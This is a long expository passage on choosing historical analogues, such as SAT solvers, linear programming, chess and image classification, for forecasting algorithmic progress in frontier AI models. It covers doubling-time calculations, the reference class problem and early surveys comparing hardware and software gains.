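# Choosing a historical domain as the reference class for forecasting algorithmic progress in frontier AI models

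## What is being forecast, and why a history has to be borrowed

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods, data or training that lets a system reach the same performance with less computation. Many writers call it software progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists algorithms, computing power ("compute") and data as the three inputs that drive the most capable models. Most measurements cannot separate the effects of data from those of algorithms, so a gain from cleaner training data usually counts as algorithmic progress.

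A forecast of what frontier models, the leading AI systems, will be able to do in five years needs an estimate of how fast their algorithms will improve. These models have a short and patchy record, so forecasters often take the estimate from a field with a longer one, such as chess programs or image recognition. The set of past cases used to make a forecast is its reference class, and a field that supplies those cases is an analogue.

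### Training, inference and the size of a gain

Compute is a count of arithmetic operations. Training compute goes into building a model, and inference compute goes into running it on each task. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to work through a problem at length before answering. These models use far more inference compute per question than earlier chatbots did.

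Which kind matters depends on the forecast. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured training because they wanted to know what systems can be produced and cared less about the cost of running them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could accelerate its own development. That question requires looking at inference, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The long records in machine learning mostly concern training, while those in classical computing concern the time a program takes to solve a problem, which is closer to inference.

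An improvement usually shows up first as a better test score, but scores on different tests can't be compared directly. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert these improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as the improvement does. If a model with a new technique matches an ordinary model that had five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues caution that a technique such as calculator use may have a large gain on arithmetic and little elsewhere, whereas extra training compute tends to help on most tasks.

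Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain accumulated since some starting year. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold algorithmic saving over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They were right to call this part of their paper speculative, because the 25-fold saving came from image classifiers at one fixed level of accuracy and they applied it to very different and much larger systems.

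The size of a gain can also depend on how much compute is used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the LSTM (a standard network for text before 2017) and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that takes more compute. A gain that grows with compute in this way is called scale-dependent, and a multiplier measured on small models is a poor guide to its value on large ones.

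Most histories come as a total gain over a period, and a forecaster has to turn that into a rate. The usual unit is the doubling time: the time in which the compute-equivalent gain doubles, or, what is the same thing, in which the compute needed for fixed performance halves. Hernandez and Brown's main result, a 44-fold saving in image classification from 2012 to 2019, will serve as an example. Five doublings make 32 and six make 64, so 44 lies between them, at log₂(44) ≈ 5.46 doublings. Seven years are 84 months, and 84 ÷ 5.46 ≈ 15.4. Efficiency doubled about every 15 to 16 months; Hernandez and Brown give 16. In general:

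doubling time = length of period ÷ log₂(total gain)

gain per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Other authors prefer a yearly factor, or "log points", the natural logarithm of that factor. The notations are interchangeable:

| Doubling time | Gain per year | Log points per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.35 | 5.7× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.52 | 13× |
| 12 months | 2× | 0.69 | 32× |
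| 8.4 months | 2.7× | 0.99 | 140× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 2.3 | 100,000× |
| 2 months | 64× | 4.2 | 1 billion× |

Doubling times of 16 months and 8.4 months lead to gains that differ by a factor of ten after five years, as the last column shows. A doubling time is also only an average. If the whole 44-fold saving had arrived in 2013, with nothing afterwards, the calculation would have given the same 15.4 months.

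### Four quantities a forecaster can borrow

The rate of progress is the most obvious of them. Forecasters can use it directly in a timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) by adding it to the expected growth in physical compute and estimating when effective compute will pass some level.

Someone who expects spending on chips to slow down needs the software share, the part of a field's improvement that comes from algorithms rather than from hardware or spending. Because the gains multiply, the share is calculated with logarithms. For language models, Tadepalli uses 1.27 log points a year for algorithms, from work by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and 1.50 for training compute, which grew 4.5-fold a year. The share is 1.27 ÷ 2.77, or 46%. If algorithms had improved at the same speed while compute only doubled every two years, as in the usual statement of Moore's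 law, the share would have been 78%. A share borrowed from a field that ran on ordinary computers therefore also reflects that field's slow growth in spending.

Even for language models, the share of progress due to algorithms is disputed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain to algorithmic improvements common to all developers, compared with almost 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute. On a logarithmic scale, those improvements account for about a fifth of the combined gain. However, the study leaves out reasoning models and counts individual developers' private techniques separately.

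Returns to research, written r, are the number of doublings of software efficiency obtained for each doubling of research effort in steady growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives an example using staff numbers, in which r is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Some authors count all the effort since the field began instead of the current headcount. The two definitions agree when effort grows by a constant percentage, because total and current effort then double in the same time. The value of r matters most for takeoff, the speed at which AI improves once it can do most of the research that improves it.

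Progress can also be smooth or come in jumps. Hernandez and Brown, replotting older data, found that solvers for a class of optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with surprising regularity. They attribute some of that regularity to the benchmark, which averages over many problems of varying difficulty. Progress in language models looks less smooth. When Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the gains up to 2023 from individual changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of training data made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. That figure is extrapolated from small experiments to far larger training runs. If it is even roughly right, a smooth curve fitted to the same years hides how much of the progress came from these two changes, and a forecaster should widen the range of outcomes for any short period.

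A field can be a good guide to one of these quantities and a poor guide to another. In Tadepalli's collection of published estimates, the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 9 months in image classification and every 8.4 months in language modelling, so a forecaster who borrowed the rate from vision would have been nearly right about language. But the estimates of r are 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language, which means three doublings of research effort would multiply efficiency about 14-fold in vision and about 51-fold in language. The ranges overlap (0.73 to 2.09 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the true values may be closer together than the central estimates. Even so, similar rates of progress are no evidence of similar returns, since one field may have needed a much faster-growing research effort to keep up the same pace.

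### Why the record of frontier models is not enough

Why not simply measure frontier models and extrapolate? People do, and the results are hard to use.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that estimates of algorithmic progress in language models cover fewer years than those for older fields and are therefore less certain. Reasoning models, which most forecasts are now about, reached the public only in late 2024, so there are only about two years of data on them.

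The record is also full of gaps. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains that estimating algorithmic progress from published models requires each model's training compute, some measure of its capability, and its release date. Laboratories often don't disclose training compute. Capability is hard to track over time because models reach the top of a benchmark before it has been in use long enough to show a trend. Ho also finds too little public compute data to work out a reliable trend for post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a reasoning model.

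Both problems arise because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard method to the way economists estimate productivity. Researchers measure the whole improvement, subtract what extra training compute explains, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. Any error in the compute figure ends up in the remainder. Small samples make this worse. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a five-fold gain in one month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year. Ho treats it as an obvious outlier, but a trend line fitted to a handful of models can easily include one.

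*The Closing Window* (2026) summarises published rates of algorithmic progress as 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The upper figure matches MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Over three years, the lower rate compounds to 27-fold and the upper to 216,000-fold. A range this wide hardly constrains a forecast. This is the best argument for looking to an older field, which may have decades of data, public code and programs that anyone can still run on a known machine.

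A forecaster who borrows an older history gives up relevance. Hernandez and Brown left open whether their vision trend would carry over to other AI tasks. They expected similar rates of progress where investment was heavy and everyone agreed that progress had been large, but they allowed that the same techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks. An older record can also be imprecise. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the source of the 9-month figure, reports a 95% interval from under 4 months to over 25.

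### The candidate fields

The oldest candidates come from classical computing. In linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, researchers can time successive releases of commercial software on the same hardware. SAT solving, the search for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, allows an unusually clean comparison. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how one team ran modern solvers on computers from 1999 and old solvers on modern computers, and found that the two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

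Chess is valuable for estimating r because chess engines have a rating scale that lets researchers convert playing strength into equivalent hardware speed. It is the only software field that *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats as a full case study. The other software fields had so little data that the analysis relied on prior assumptions.

Image classification is the first candidate that works by training neural networks, and its data include direct counts of the training operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots has learning curves for many published algorithms, but these usually measure how much practice a system needs rather than how much compute. Speech recognition and machine translation involve language, and both have scores on shared tests from before and after neural networks were adopted.

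Early language models most resemble current ones because they were also trained to predict text. Ho and colleagues based their estimate of 8.4 months on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured only the first stage of training and deliberately excluded the later techniques that give reasoning models much of their ability.

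## What a historical domain must share with frontier models

A frontier language model is a neural network, like an image classifier. It also handles text, like a machine translation system, and it is software, like a linear programming solver. These comparisons lead to fields with different histories, so a forecaster needs some reason to prefer one of them.

### The reference class problem

Narrowing the description doesn't always help. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that SAT solvers gained 5% to 15% a year in recent competitions. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, a relative of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year. Both kinds of solver search through huge numbers of combinations, so someone forecasting a third kind could cite either rate. Over five years, a 15% annual gain compounds to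 about a factor of 2, while annual doubling compounds to a factor of 32.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who understood probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of cases, described the problem in 1949. A single event belongs to many classes, and each may give it a different probability. He recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but this doesn't settle the choice when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Image classifiers resemble current language models in being neural networks, while older translation programs resemble them in processing text. The narrower class with both features, neural networks for text, has a much shorter record.

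Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem extends beyond Reichenbach's view of probability. He says accounts that treat probability as logical support or degree of belief either face their own version of it or give little guidance on what to expect. So a forecaster who calls a doubling time a personal judgement still has to explain why, for example, computer vision influenced it more than chess.

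### The outside view

Forecasters use reference classes because planners who ignore them tend to underestimate time and cost. Each possible delay looks unlikely, and planners overlook how probable it is that at least one will happen. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) contrasts an internal approach, in which the forecaster works through the details of the case at hand, with an external approach, in which the forecaster starts from how similar cases turned out. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view.

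Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's experience with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Team members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months to finish. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting, the practical version of the outside view, in three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

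Reference class forecasting has a fairly good record in construction, though results depend on which past projects are in the class. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results with some failures. In one of the studies they cover, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat two standard alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. In another, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that matching on more properties raised accuracy but left fewer projects in the class, which made the results less reliable.

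Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for someone predicting the sales of a book. Hardcover novels are a large but very mixed class. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new one may sell far more or far fewer copies than any of those. Early language models have the same drawback as the author's previous books. They are the closest match to current models, but their developers trained them with far less compute.

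Reference class forecasting is also harder to apply to algorithmic progress because only a handful of software fields have a usable record, while a railway planner may have dozens of past railways to draw on. A forecaster who uses just one of those fields has a single rate and no distribution, so the forecast is, strictly speaking, an analogy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* recommends dropping the term "outside view" because people now apply it to many kinds of reasoning besides reference class forecasting.

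### Picking the class that suits the answer

The standard objection is that people choose a conclusion first and then find a reference class that supports it. Yudkowsky (2005) raised this in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, during a mailing-list argument about when AI would arrive. He held that an outside view needs cases almost as alike as repeated draws from one distribution, and that no past situation was similar enough. He wrote that people who offer analogies instead have usually settled on the result beforehand. Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that there were many ways to make useful comparisons without such close similarity. He suggested looking at earlier predictions of events that the forecaster had called unprecedented.

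Yudkowsky's requirement looks too strict, since the method has helped planners even though construction projects differ a great deal. His suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. *Inside Outside View* illustrates the stalemate that can follow when one person forecasts the effects of the Internet from the invention of agriculture, another forecasts them from television, and both claim to be taking the outside view. The same can happen with algorithms if people who expect rapid progress cite mixed integer programming and those who don't cite SAT.

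Stating the criteria in advance is a partial remedy. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a recommendation by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer to gather a large pool of past cases, then select from it by specified criteria. A forecaster can list the candidate fields, judge each one against the criteria, and look up the doubling times afterwards. Forecasters who already know the rates may still be influenced by them, but critics can check the choice against the stated criteria.

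A historical domain should match frontier models in the features that affect how algorithmic progress comes about and how researchers measure it. Similarity of subject is not enough. Cantarelli and colleagues describe an extreme case, fusion power, in which no plant exists to serve as a comparison. For fusion, Brown, Lux and Cowan argued for using other kinds of project with similar novelty and complexity.

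### Six tests

A field passes the **learning test** if its programs acquire their ability from data. It fails if programmers write the solution method themselves, as they do in linear programming. Someone improving a hand-written solver can often reason about why a change should help and try it on an ordinary computer. Someone changing a neural network usually has to train it to find out, so progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers. Better training data can also improve a neural network, whereas a hand-written program has no training data to improve. A forecaster should apply the test to each period separately, because some fields have switched from hand-written to learned programs. Chess engines, for example, relied on hand-written rules for decades before their developers added neural networks to judge positions.

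The **scope test** concerns what researchers were trying to improve. Frontier developers want models that can do many kinds of work, whereas a chess engine only has to win at chess. Researchers with one fixed target can tune for it, and Grace expects progress on well-defined measures to overstate progress on the vaguer qualities that people may care about more. Her example is speech recognition, where accuracy in specific circumstances is easier to measure than the range of circumstances in which a system works well. Progress on a single task can also understate broader progress, because it may slow once little room for improvement remains. Repeated use of the same published problems is a warning sign. Grace notes that some apparent progress in SAT competitions could come from tuning solvers to problems reused from earlier years.

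To pass the **measurement test**, a field needs a record of how much less compute later methods required for the same performance. Other measures can make the same history appear to speed up or slow down. A translation program that goes from 30% to 31% accuracy eliminates about 1.4% of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 91% eliminates 10%. In chess, if doubling an engine's speed adds 60 rating points at one level of play and 30 at a higher level, a software improvement worth 60 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at the lower level and 4 at the higher one. This conversion requires experiments that relate the score to compute, so a field that has only scores fails the test.

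The unit also determines which fields a forecaster can compare. Kahneman and Tversky observe that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier by percentage of cost overrun. Similarly, measuring compute saved makes algorithms from different fields easier to compare, as long as the forecaster doesn't mix savings in training with savings in inference.

The **inputs test** compares how fast research effort, in people and money, grew in the older field and in frontier AI. Ideally the rates are similar, since a field improves partly because more researchers work on it. A field fails if its effort barely grew or if nobody recorded it, and records are often missing. Grace points out that even when a chess project belongs to one person, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of the ideas come from a wider community. She thinks it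 reasonable to assume that inputs stay roughly stable over short spans of years. That may be true of some older fields, but it would be a poor assumption for frontier AI, where spending has grown quickly.

The **hardware test** is separate because compute can grow much faster than staff. At the rate Tadepalli uses, language models' training compute grows about 1,800-fold in five years, compared with less than six-fold under Moore's law. When compute grows quickly, researchers can discover methods that help mainly at large scale, as the Transformer did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A field that stayed on ordinary desktop computers had less opportunity to show such gains.

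A field also fails the hardware test if nobody can separate hardware's contribution from software's. The largest number anyone had split into its prime factors grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in the same period, and Grace could not tell how much of the increase in digits came from hardware.

A field fails the **selection test** if its record comes mainly from people who chose it to illustrate rapid improvement. Writers who want to show that algorithms matter tend to choose fields in which algorithms improved a lot, and this bias affects parts of the first surveys. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective analyses, and problems that researchers chose early more than problems they chose after some progress.

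A sample of fast fields may not suit frontier AI, even though frontier AI is also known for rapid improvement, because its progress could regress to the mean. In Kahneman and Tversky's account of regression, firms that did exceptionally well last year will, on average, do somewhat less well this year, because chance contributed to the exceptional result. Grace does see a use for an optimistic sample in estimating the high end of the range.

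### Which test matters for which quantity

Counting how many tests a field passes would be a mistake, because each borrowed quantity depends mainly on a different one.

| Borrowed quantity | Test that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | Measurement | A doubling time requires a record of compute saved at fixed performance |
| Returns to research (r) | Inputs | The growth of research effort is the number that r divides by |
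| Software share | Hardware | Faster growth in compute lowers the share even if algorithms improve at the same speed |
| Smoothness | Scope | An average over many problems can hide jumps on individual ones |

The inputs test matters for the rate as well, because of how the rate and r are related. In steady growth:

growth rate of efficiency = r × growth rate of research effort

Suppose that efficiency in an older field doubled every 12 months while research effort doubled every 24. Efficiency grew twice as fast as effort, so r is 2. If effort in frontier AI doubles every 12 months and the returns are the same, efficiency will double every 6 months. Over five years, it would grow about 1,000-fold. A forecaster who used the older field's 12-month doubling time would predict only 32-fold growth.

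Errors in the effort figures cause errors in r. If effort in the older field had really doubled every 12 months, r would be 1. If effort hadn't grown at all, calculating r would mean dividing by zero. A constant number of researchers doesn't show what a growing number would have achieved. Returns may also depend on how fast effort grows, since people who join a field all at once may duplicate each other's work. That is a reason to prefer a field whose effort grew about as fast as frontier AI's, even when slower-growing fields kept better records.

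The unit matters for r too. Grace suggests that to judge whether self-improvement would accelerate, we should probably measure progress in the same unit as the inputs. If AI systems do the research, that unit is compute, so an r calculated from rating points or percentage accuracy is of little use until it is converted.

The tests for learning and scope bear on whether a relation that held in the older field is likely to hold again. No formula contains a term for either, so a forecaster who borrows from a field that fails them can only allow for a wider range of outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky's rule for uncertain predictions is that the less a piece of evidence helps to predict the outcome, the closer the forecast should stay to the average of the class. This suggests that a forecaster with several candidate fields should move the central estimate from that of the badly matched field towards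 the average of them all.

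## What the early surveys found about hardware and software

Before anyone had measured algorithmic progress in neural networks directly, writers on AI often used the rule of thumb that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware. The rule comes from Grace's 2013 survey of six domains: SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear and mixed integer programming) and machine learning.

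Grace was interested in a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. She reasoned that if algorithms in many fields reliably took between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She added that historical rates were weak evidence about the period after human-level AI, because investment would probably be much larger and researchers more productive. She called the survey a collection of first glances and did little statistical analysis.

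### Subtracting the hardware

Old programs usually ran on old computers, so a field's record of progress mixes hardware and software improvements. Where nobody had rerun the programs on the same machine, Grace estimated how much improvement faster hardware alone would have produced and subtracted that from the total. She often had to assume that developers used the best machines of their time.

In chess, the split between hardware and software depends heavily on how much a doubling of processor speed is estimated to improve play. The best programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades. Grace found estimates of the gain per doubling that ranged from 30 points or less to 60. If speed doubles every two years, then at 60 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points a year and software for 20. At 30 points per doubling, hardware accounts for 15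 and software for 35. Grace settled on about half each and described the hardware estimates as very noisy.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is the unit of head start that a stronger player gives a weaker one). Grace again credited hardware with about half of the improvement. Many of the ratings came from an online server where people could run their programs on any computer, and they tended to use better computers for important competitions.

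For physics, Grace had a graph of magnetic fusion simulations from *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (Keyes and colleagues, 2004). It showed software contributing about as much as hardware, but came with little explanation. Keyes and colleagues apparently wanted to encourage support for such simulations, and Grace suspected they had picked examples that showed progress.

The method did not work for factoring, because record attempts had no time limit. The processor time used for each record rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. Grace did not know how much extra time a longer number should need, and so could not work out what better algorithms had contributed.

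For SAT solving and mixed integer programming, there was no need to subtract hardware gains. The SAT competition ran every solver on the same computers in 2007 and 2009, and on somewhat newer ones in 2011. Grace summarised progress as 5 to 15% a year, but her detailed results are higher. On 189 industrial and hand-made problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. It fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. Grace thought this difference was too large for the new computers to explain. On randomly generated problems, the average fall was 12% a year at the 25th percentile of solving times and 29% at the 75th.

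These figures lead to very different forecasts. A 5% annual gain means doubling every 14 years, while a 29% annual cut in solving time means doubling speed every two years. Among the industrial and hand-made problems, harder ones also improved faster: those that had first taken over 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, and those that had taken under one second by 9%. This resembles the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues later found in neural networks, though here the scale is that of the problem.

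For mixed integer programming, Grace used tests by Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers. Bixby timed successive versions of the CPLEX solver, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same hardware. Speed doubled each year on average, but some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

### How well the rule fits its own evidence

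If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the rule, applied on a logarithmic scale, implies that algorithms double in efficiency every two to four years. Software then accounts for between a third and a half of the combined progress.

The ratios in Grace's own fields vary more than that. Under the same assumption about hardware, the yearly doubling in mixed integer programming is 200% of the hardware gain. The ratio for SAT is 14 to 40% using the summary's figures, or about 60% using the 19% average. The rule fits chess, Go and physics best, because hardware and software are each credited with half the progress there, which gives a ratio of 100%. But those splits were either rough estimates or came from people arguing for a position. Mixed integer programming and SAT deserve more weight because they were tested on nearly constant hardware, and their ratios differ at least threefold.

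Grace's machine learning data are inconclusive because they mostly record percentage accuracy. Progress in accuracy had slowed sharply, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much compute better methods saved.

### The 43,000-fold speedup

The best-known number in this literature comes from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. He described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming methods of the day, but took about one minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 of this 43-million-fold speedup to faster processors and a factor of roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

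The 43,000-fold algorithmic gain is log₂(43,000) ≈ 15.4 doublings. Over fifteen years, that is one doubling every 11.7 months. The 1,000-fold hardware gain is about 10 doublings, or one every 18 months. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware, although the algorithmic gain was 43 times as large.

The figures reached a wide audience through *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advise the US president. The report claimed that in many areas the gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson, 2021) points out that the data behind this conclusion came from linear solvers. PCAST also conceded, in a passage reproduced in StorageMojo's *will algorithms leap moores wall* (2011),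 that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was hard to quantify because much of it was in quality rather than speed.

The number was repeated more widely than the caveat. The New York Times, as excerpted in insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011), presented Grötschel's example as a study of progress over 15 years. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* describes the same source as commentary, and Grace traced it to slides from a talk. The example concerns one problem, which she thought Grötschel had very likely chosen because the speedup was large.

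Other comparisons from the same period gave similar results. Bixby reported a 3,300-fold algorithmic gain and a 1,600-fold hardware gain for one type of linear programming, with little further algorithmic progress after 2004. Hernandez and Brown extended Bixby's record for mixed integer programming to 21 years and put the hardware gain over that period at about 1,500-fold. Keyes and colleagues cited simulations of spin systems (simplified models of magnets) in which algorithms improved by seven orders of magnitude and hardware by three. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes comparable claims for sparse linear systems (large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero) and for the N-body problem (the motion of many objects that attract one another).

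| Example | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Algorithms as % of hardware (log scale) | Algorithmic doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 154% | 12 months |
| One type of linear programming | Not stated | 1,600× | 3,300× | 110% | Unknown |
| Mixed integer programming | 21 years | 1,500× | about 700,000× | 184% | 13 months |
| Spin systems | 1970–1995 | 1,000× | 10 million× | 233% | 13 months |
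| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 10,000× | 1 million× | 150% | 15 months |
| N-body problem | 30 years | 10 million× | 10 billion× | 143% | 11 months |

Every ratio in the table is above 100%, the top of Grace's range. Selection probably explains much of the difference. Hernandez and Brown raise a related concern about mixed integer programming. Bixby, who built the benchmark and analysed the results, was chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, and had an incentive to show progress. They also identify an error that understates progress. Bixby stopped each search after 30,000 seconds and recorded that time, even for early solvers that would have needed longer.

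SAT gives the clearest sign of how much selection can matter, because Grace had both hand-picked problems and competition results. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, had collected problems to illustrate how fast solvers for practical uses had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold gain in two years, though the hardware is unclear. In the competitions, the average time for industrial and hand-made problems fell by 35% over two years, roughly a 1.5-fold gain. Some of the contrast may reflect a real difference in the rate of progress, since the periods differ, and Grace's averaging method understates progress somewhat, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap of four orders of magnitude. Marques-Silva's collection also includes a problem that no listed solver finished within the time limit in any of the years he reported.

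### Hanson's question

Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, saw a draft of Grace's survey and asked why hardware and algorithms should improve at similar rates. By his reading, the two growth rates were well within a factor of two of each other. Yet large companies with huge economies of scale make hardware, while algorithms seem to come from many small groups that copy each other and concentrate on their own problems.

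Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies might allow more formal reasoning and so improve faster, but many don't improve nearly as quickly. Better software tools might help both hardware designers and programmers, but people who describe the two fields don't give such tools much credit. New algorithms might be what makes each generation of hardware possible, but that wasn't what he had heard from the industry. He found the fourth explanation most plausible, which is that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, and faster computers let them test more of those ideas.

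He later added a variant in which people already know the better algorithm but can't use it yet. Some methods have a high fixed overhead and are only worthwhile on large problems, so programmers adopt them as computers become more powerful. A commenter suggested instead that specialised programming languages had made it easier to express complicated ideas.

Hanson argued that if hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, algorithms that run on a single processor should improve more slowly once single processors stop getting much faster, while parallel algorithms should keep their pace. The solver records give mixed evidence. Bixby's linear programming example gained little after 2004, around the time that single-processor speeds levelled off, but mixed integer solvers kept doubling in speed about every 13 months. Hanson also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research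 over algorithm research, and that huge gains from algorithms that improve themselves were less likely.

Selection bias may explain part of the coincidence, since people seldom compare a field with Moore's law if its algorithms barely improved. Hanson's evidence also overlaps with Grace's. Both used Grötschel's problem, and Hanson quoted her draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

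The rule's prediction for frontier AI depends on whether hardware drives algorithms. In the fields Grace studied, better hardware mostly meant faster processors, but frontier developers also buy many more chips each year. The rule predicts an algorithmic gain of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year if it is applied to Moore's law, and 2.1- to 4.5-fold if it is applied to the 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute that Tadepalli uses. Tadepalli's rate for language-model algorithms is about 3.6-fold a year, which is within the second range and far above the first. This is consistent with compute for experiments driving progress, but research staff and spending grew over the same years and could also explain the rate.

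### How the rule entered AI forecasting

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cited Grace's 50 to 100% rule while arguing that forecasters should model hardware explicitly. He described several links between hardware and software, including the one Hanson favoured, that faster machines let researchers run more experiments. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, repeated the rule "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017). It noted that it had not updated the figures since 2013 and that machine learning seemed to have sped up since then.

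Hernandez and Brown quoted Grace's conclusion in 2020, along with her warning that the estimates were optimistic. They observed that most of the estimates required a lot of judgement, and concluded from the survey only that algorithmic and hardware progress can be on a similar scale. Their own vision result doesn't fit Grace's conclusion, because algorithms improved 44-fold while Moore's law delivered an 11-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic gain was about 158% as large as the hardware gain.

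The same year, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published an influential AI timeline based on comparisons with biology. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints her section on algorithms. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown. She chose not to examine Grace's survey in detail because most of it dealt with tasks other than machine learning and its results were hard to convert into compute saved at fixed performance. Instead, she relied on a summary by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the six domains were consistent with the required compute halving every 13 to 36 months.

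One end of Christiano's range fits mixed integer programming, but the range implies faster progress than Grace found for SAT. Even the 19% average from her detailed results implies a halving time of about 39 months, and the 5 to 15% in her summary implies 5 to 14 years. Cotra chose a slower rate than her sources suggested, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that doesn't exist yet.

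In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) named Grace's survey and Hernandez and Brown's work as the two sources for her approach to algorithmic progress. A participant, MaxRa, found the survey "a little bit unsatisfying" because fields such as SAT, factoring and linear optimisation seemed to him only weakly analogous to developing general thinking abilities. He thought that in the older fields hundreds of researchers made small refinements to very specific problems, while AI advanced through fairly simple new ideas such as the Transformer. He suggested looking at younger fields of computer science and asking practitioners how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them.

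His doubts about relevance were reasonable, and the rates did turn out to be a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's assumption at about 30% a year and compares it with a later Epoch AI estimate of 200%, or a doubling every 7.6 months. The doubling time was 12 or 13 months for mixed integer programming, one of the fastest fields in Grace's survey, and 11 months even for the N-body example. People had probably picked many of the old examples for their fast progress, yet language models still improved faster. This is a reason not to treat the fastest classical rate as a ceiling.

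## Classical algorithms as the analogue

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published better evidence on the kinds of software the early surveys covered. Some ran old and new solvers on the same machines, and others counted improvements across more than a hundred families of algorithms. Most of the rates of improvement they found are lower than those in the early surveys.

### What the solvers do

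A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and can also prove that none exist. Engineers use such proofs to check that a chip design never breaks a given rule. A factory might use a linear programming solver to decide how much of each product to make with limited machines and materials. If some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries, a mixed integer solver usually splits the problem into branches, solves a linear program for each, and discards branches that can't contain the best answer.

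### The SAT time leap

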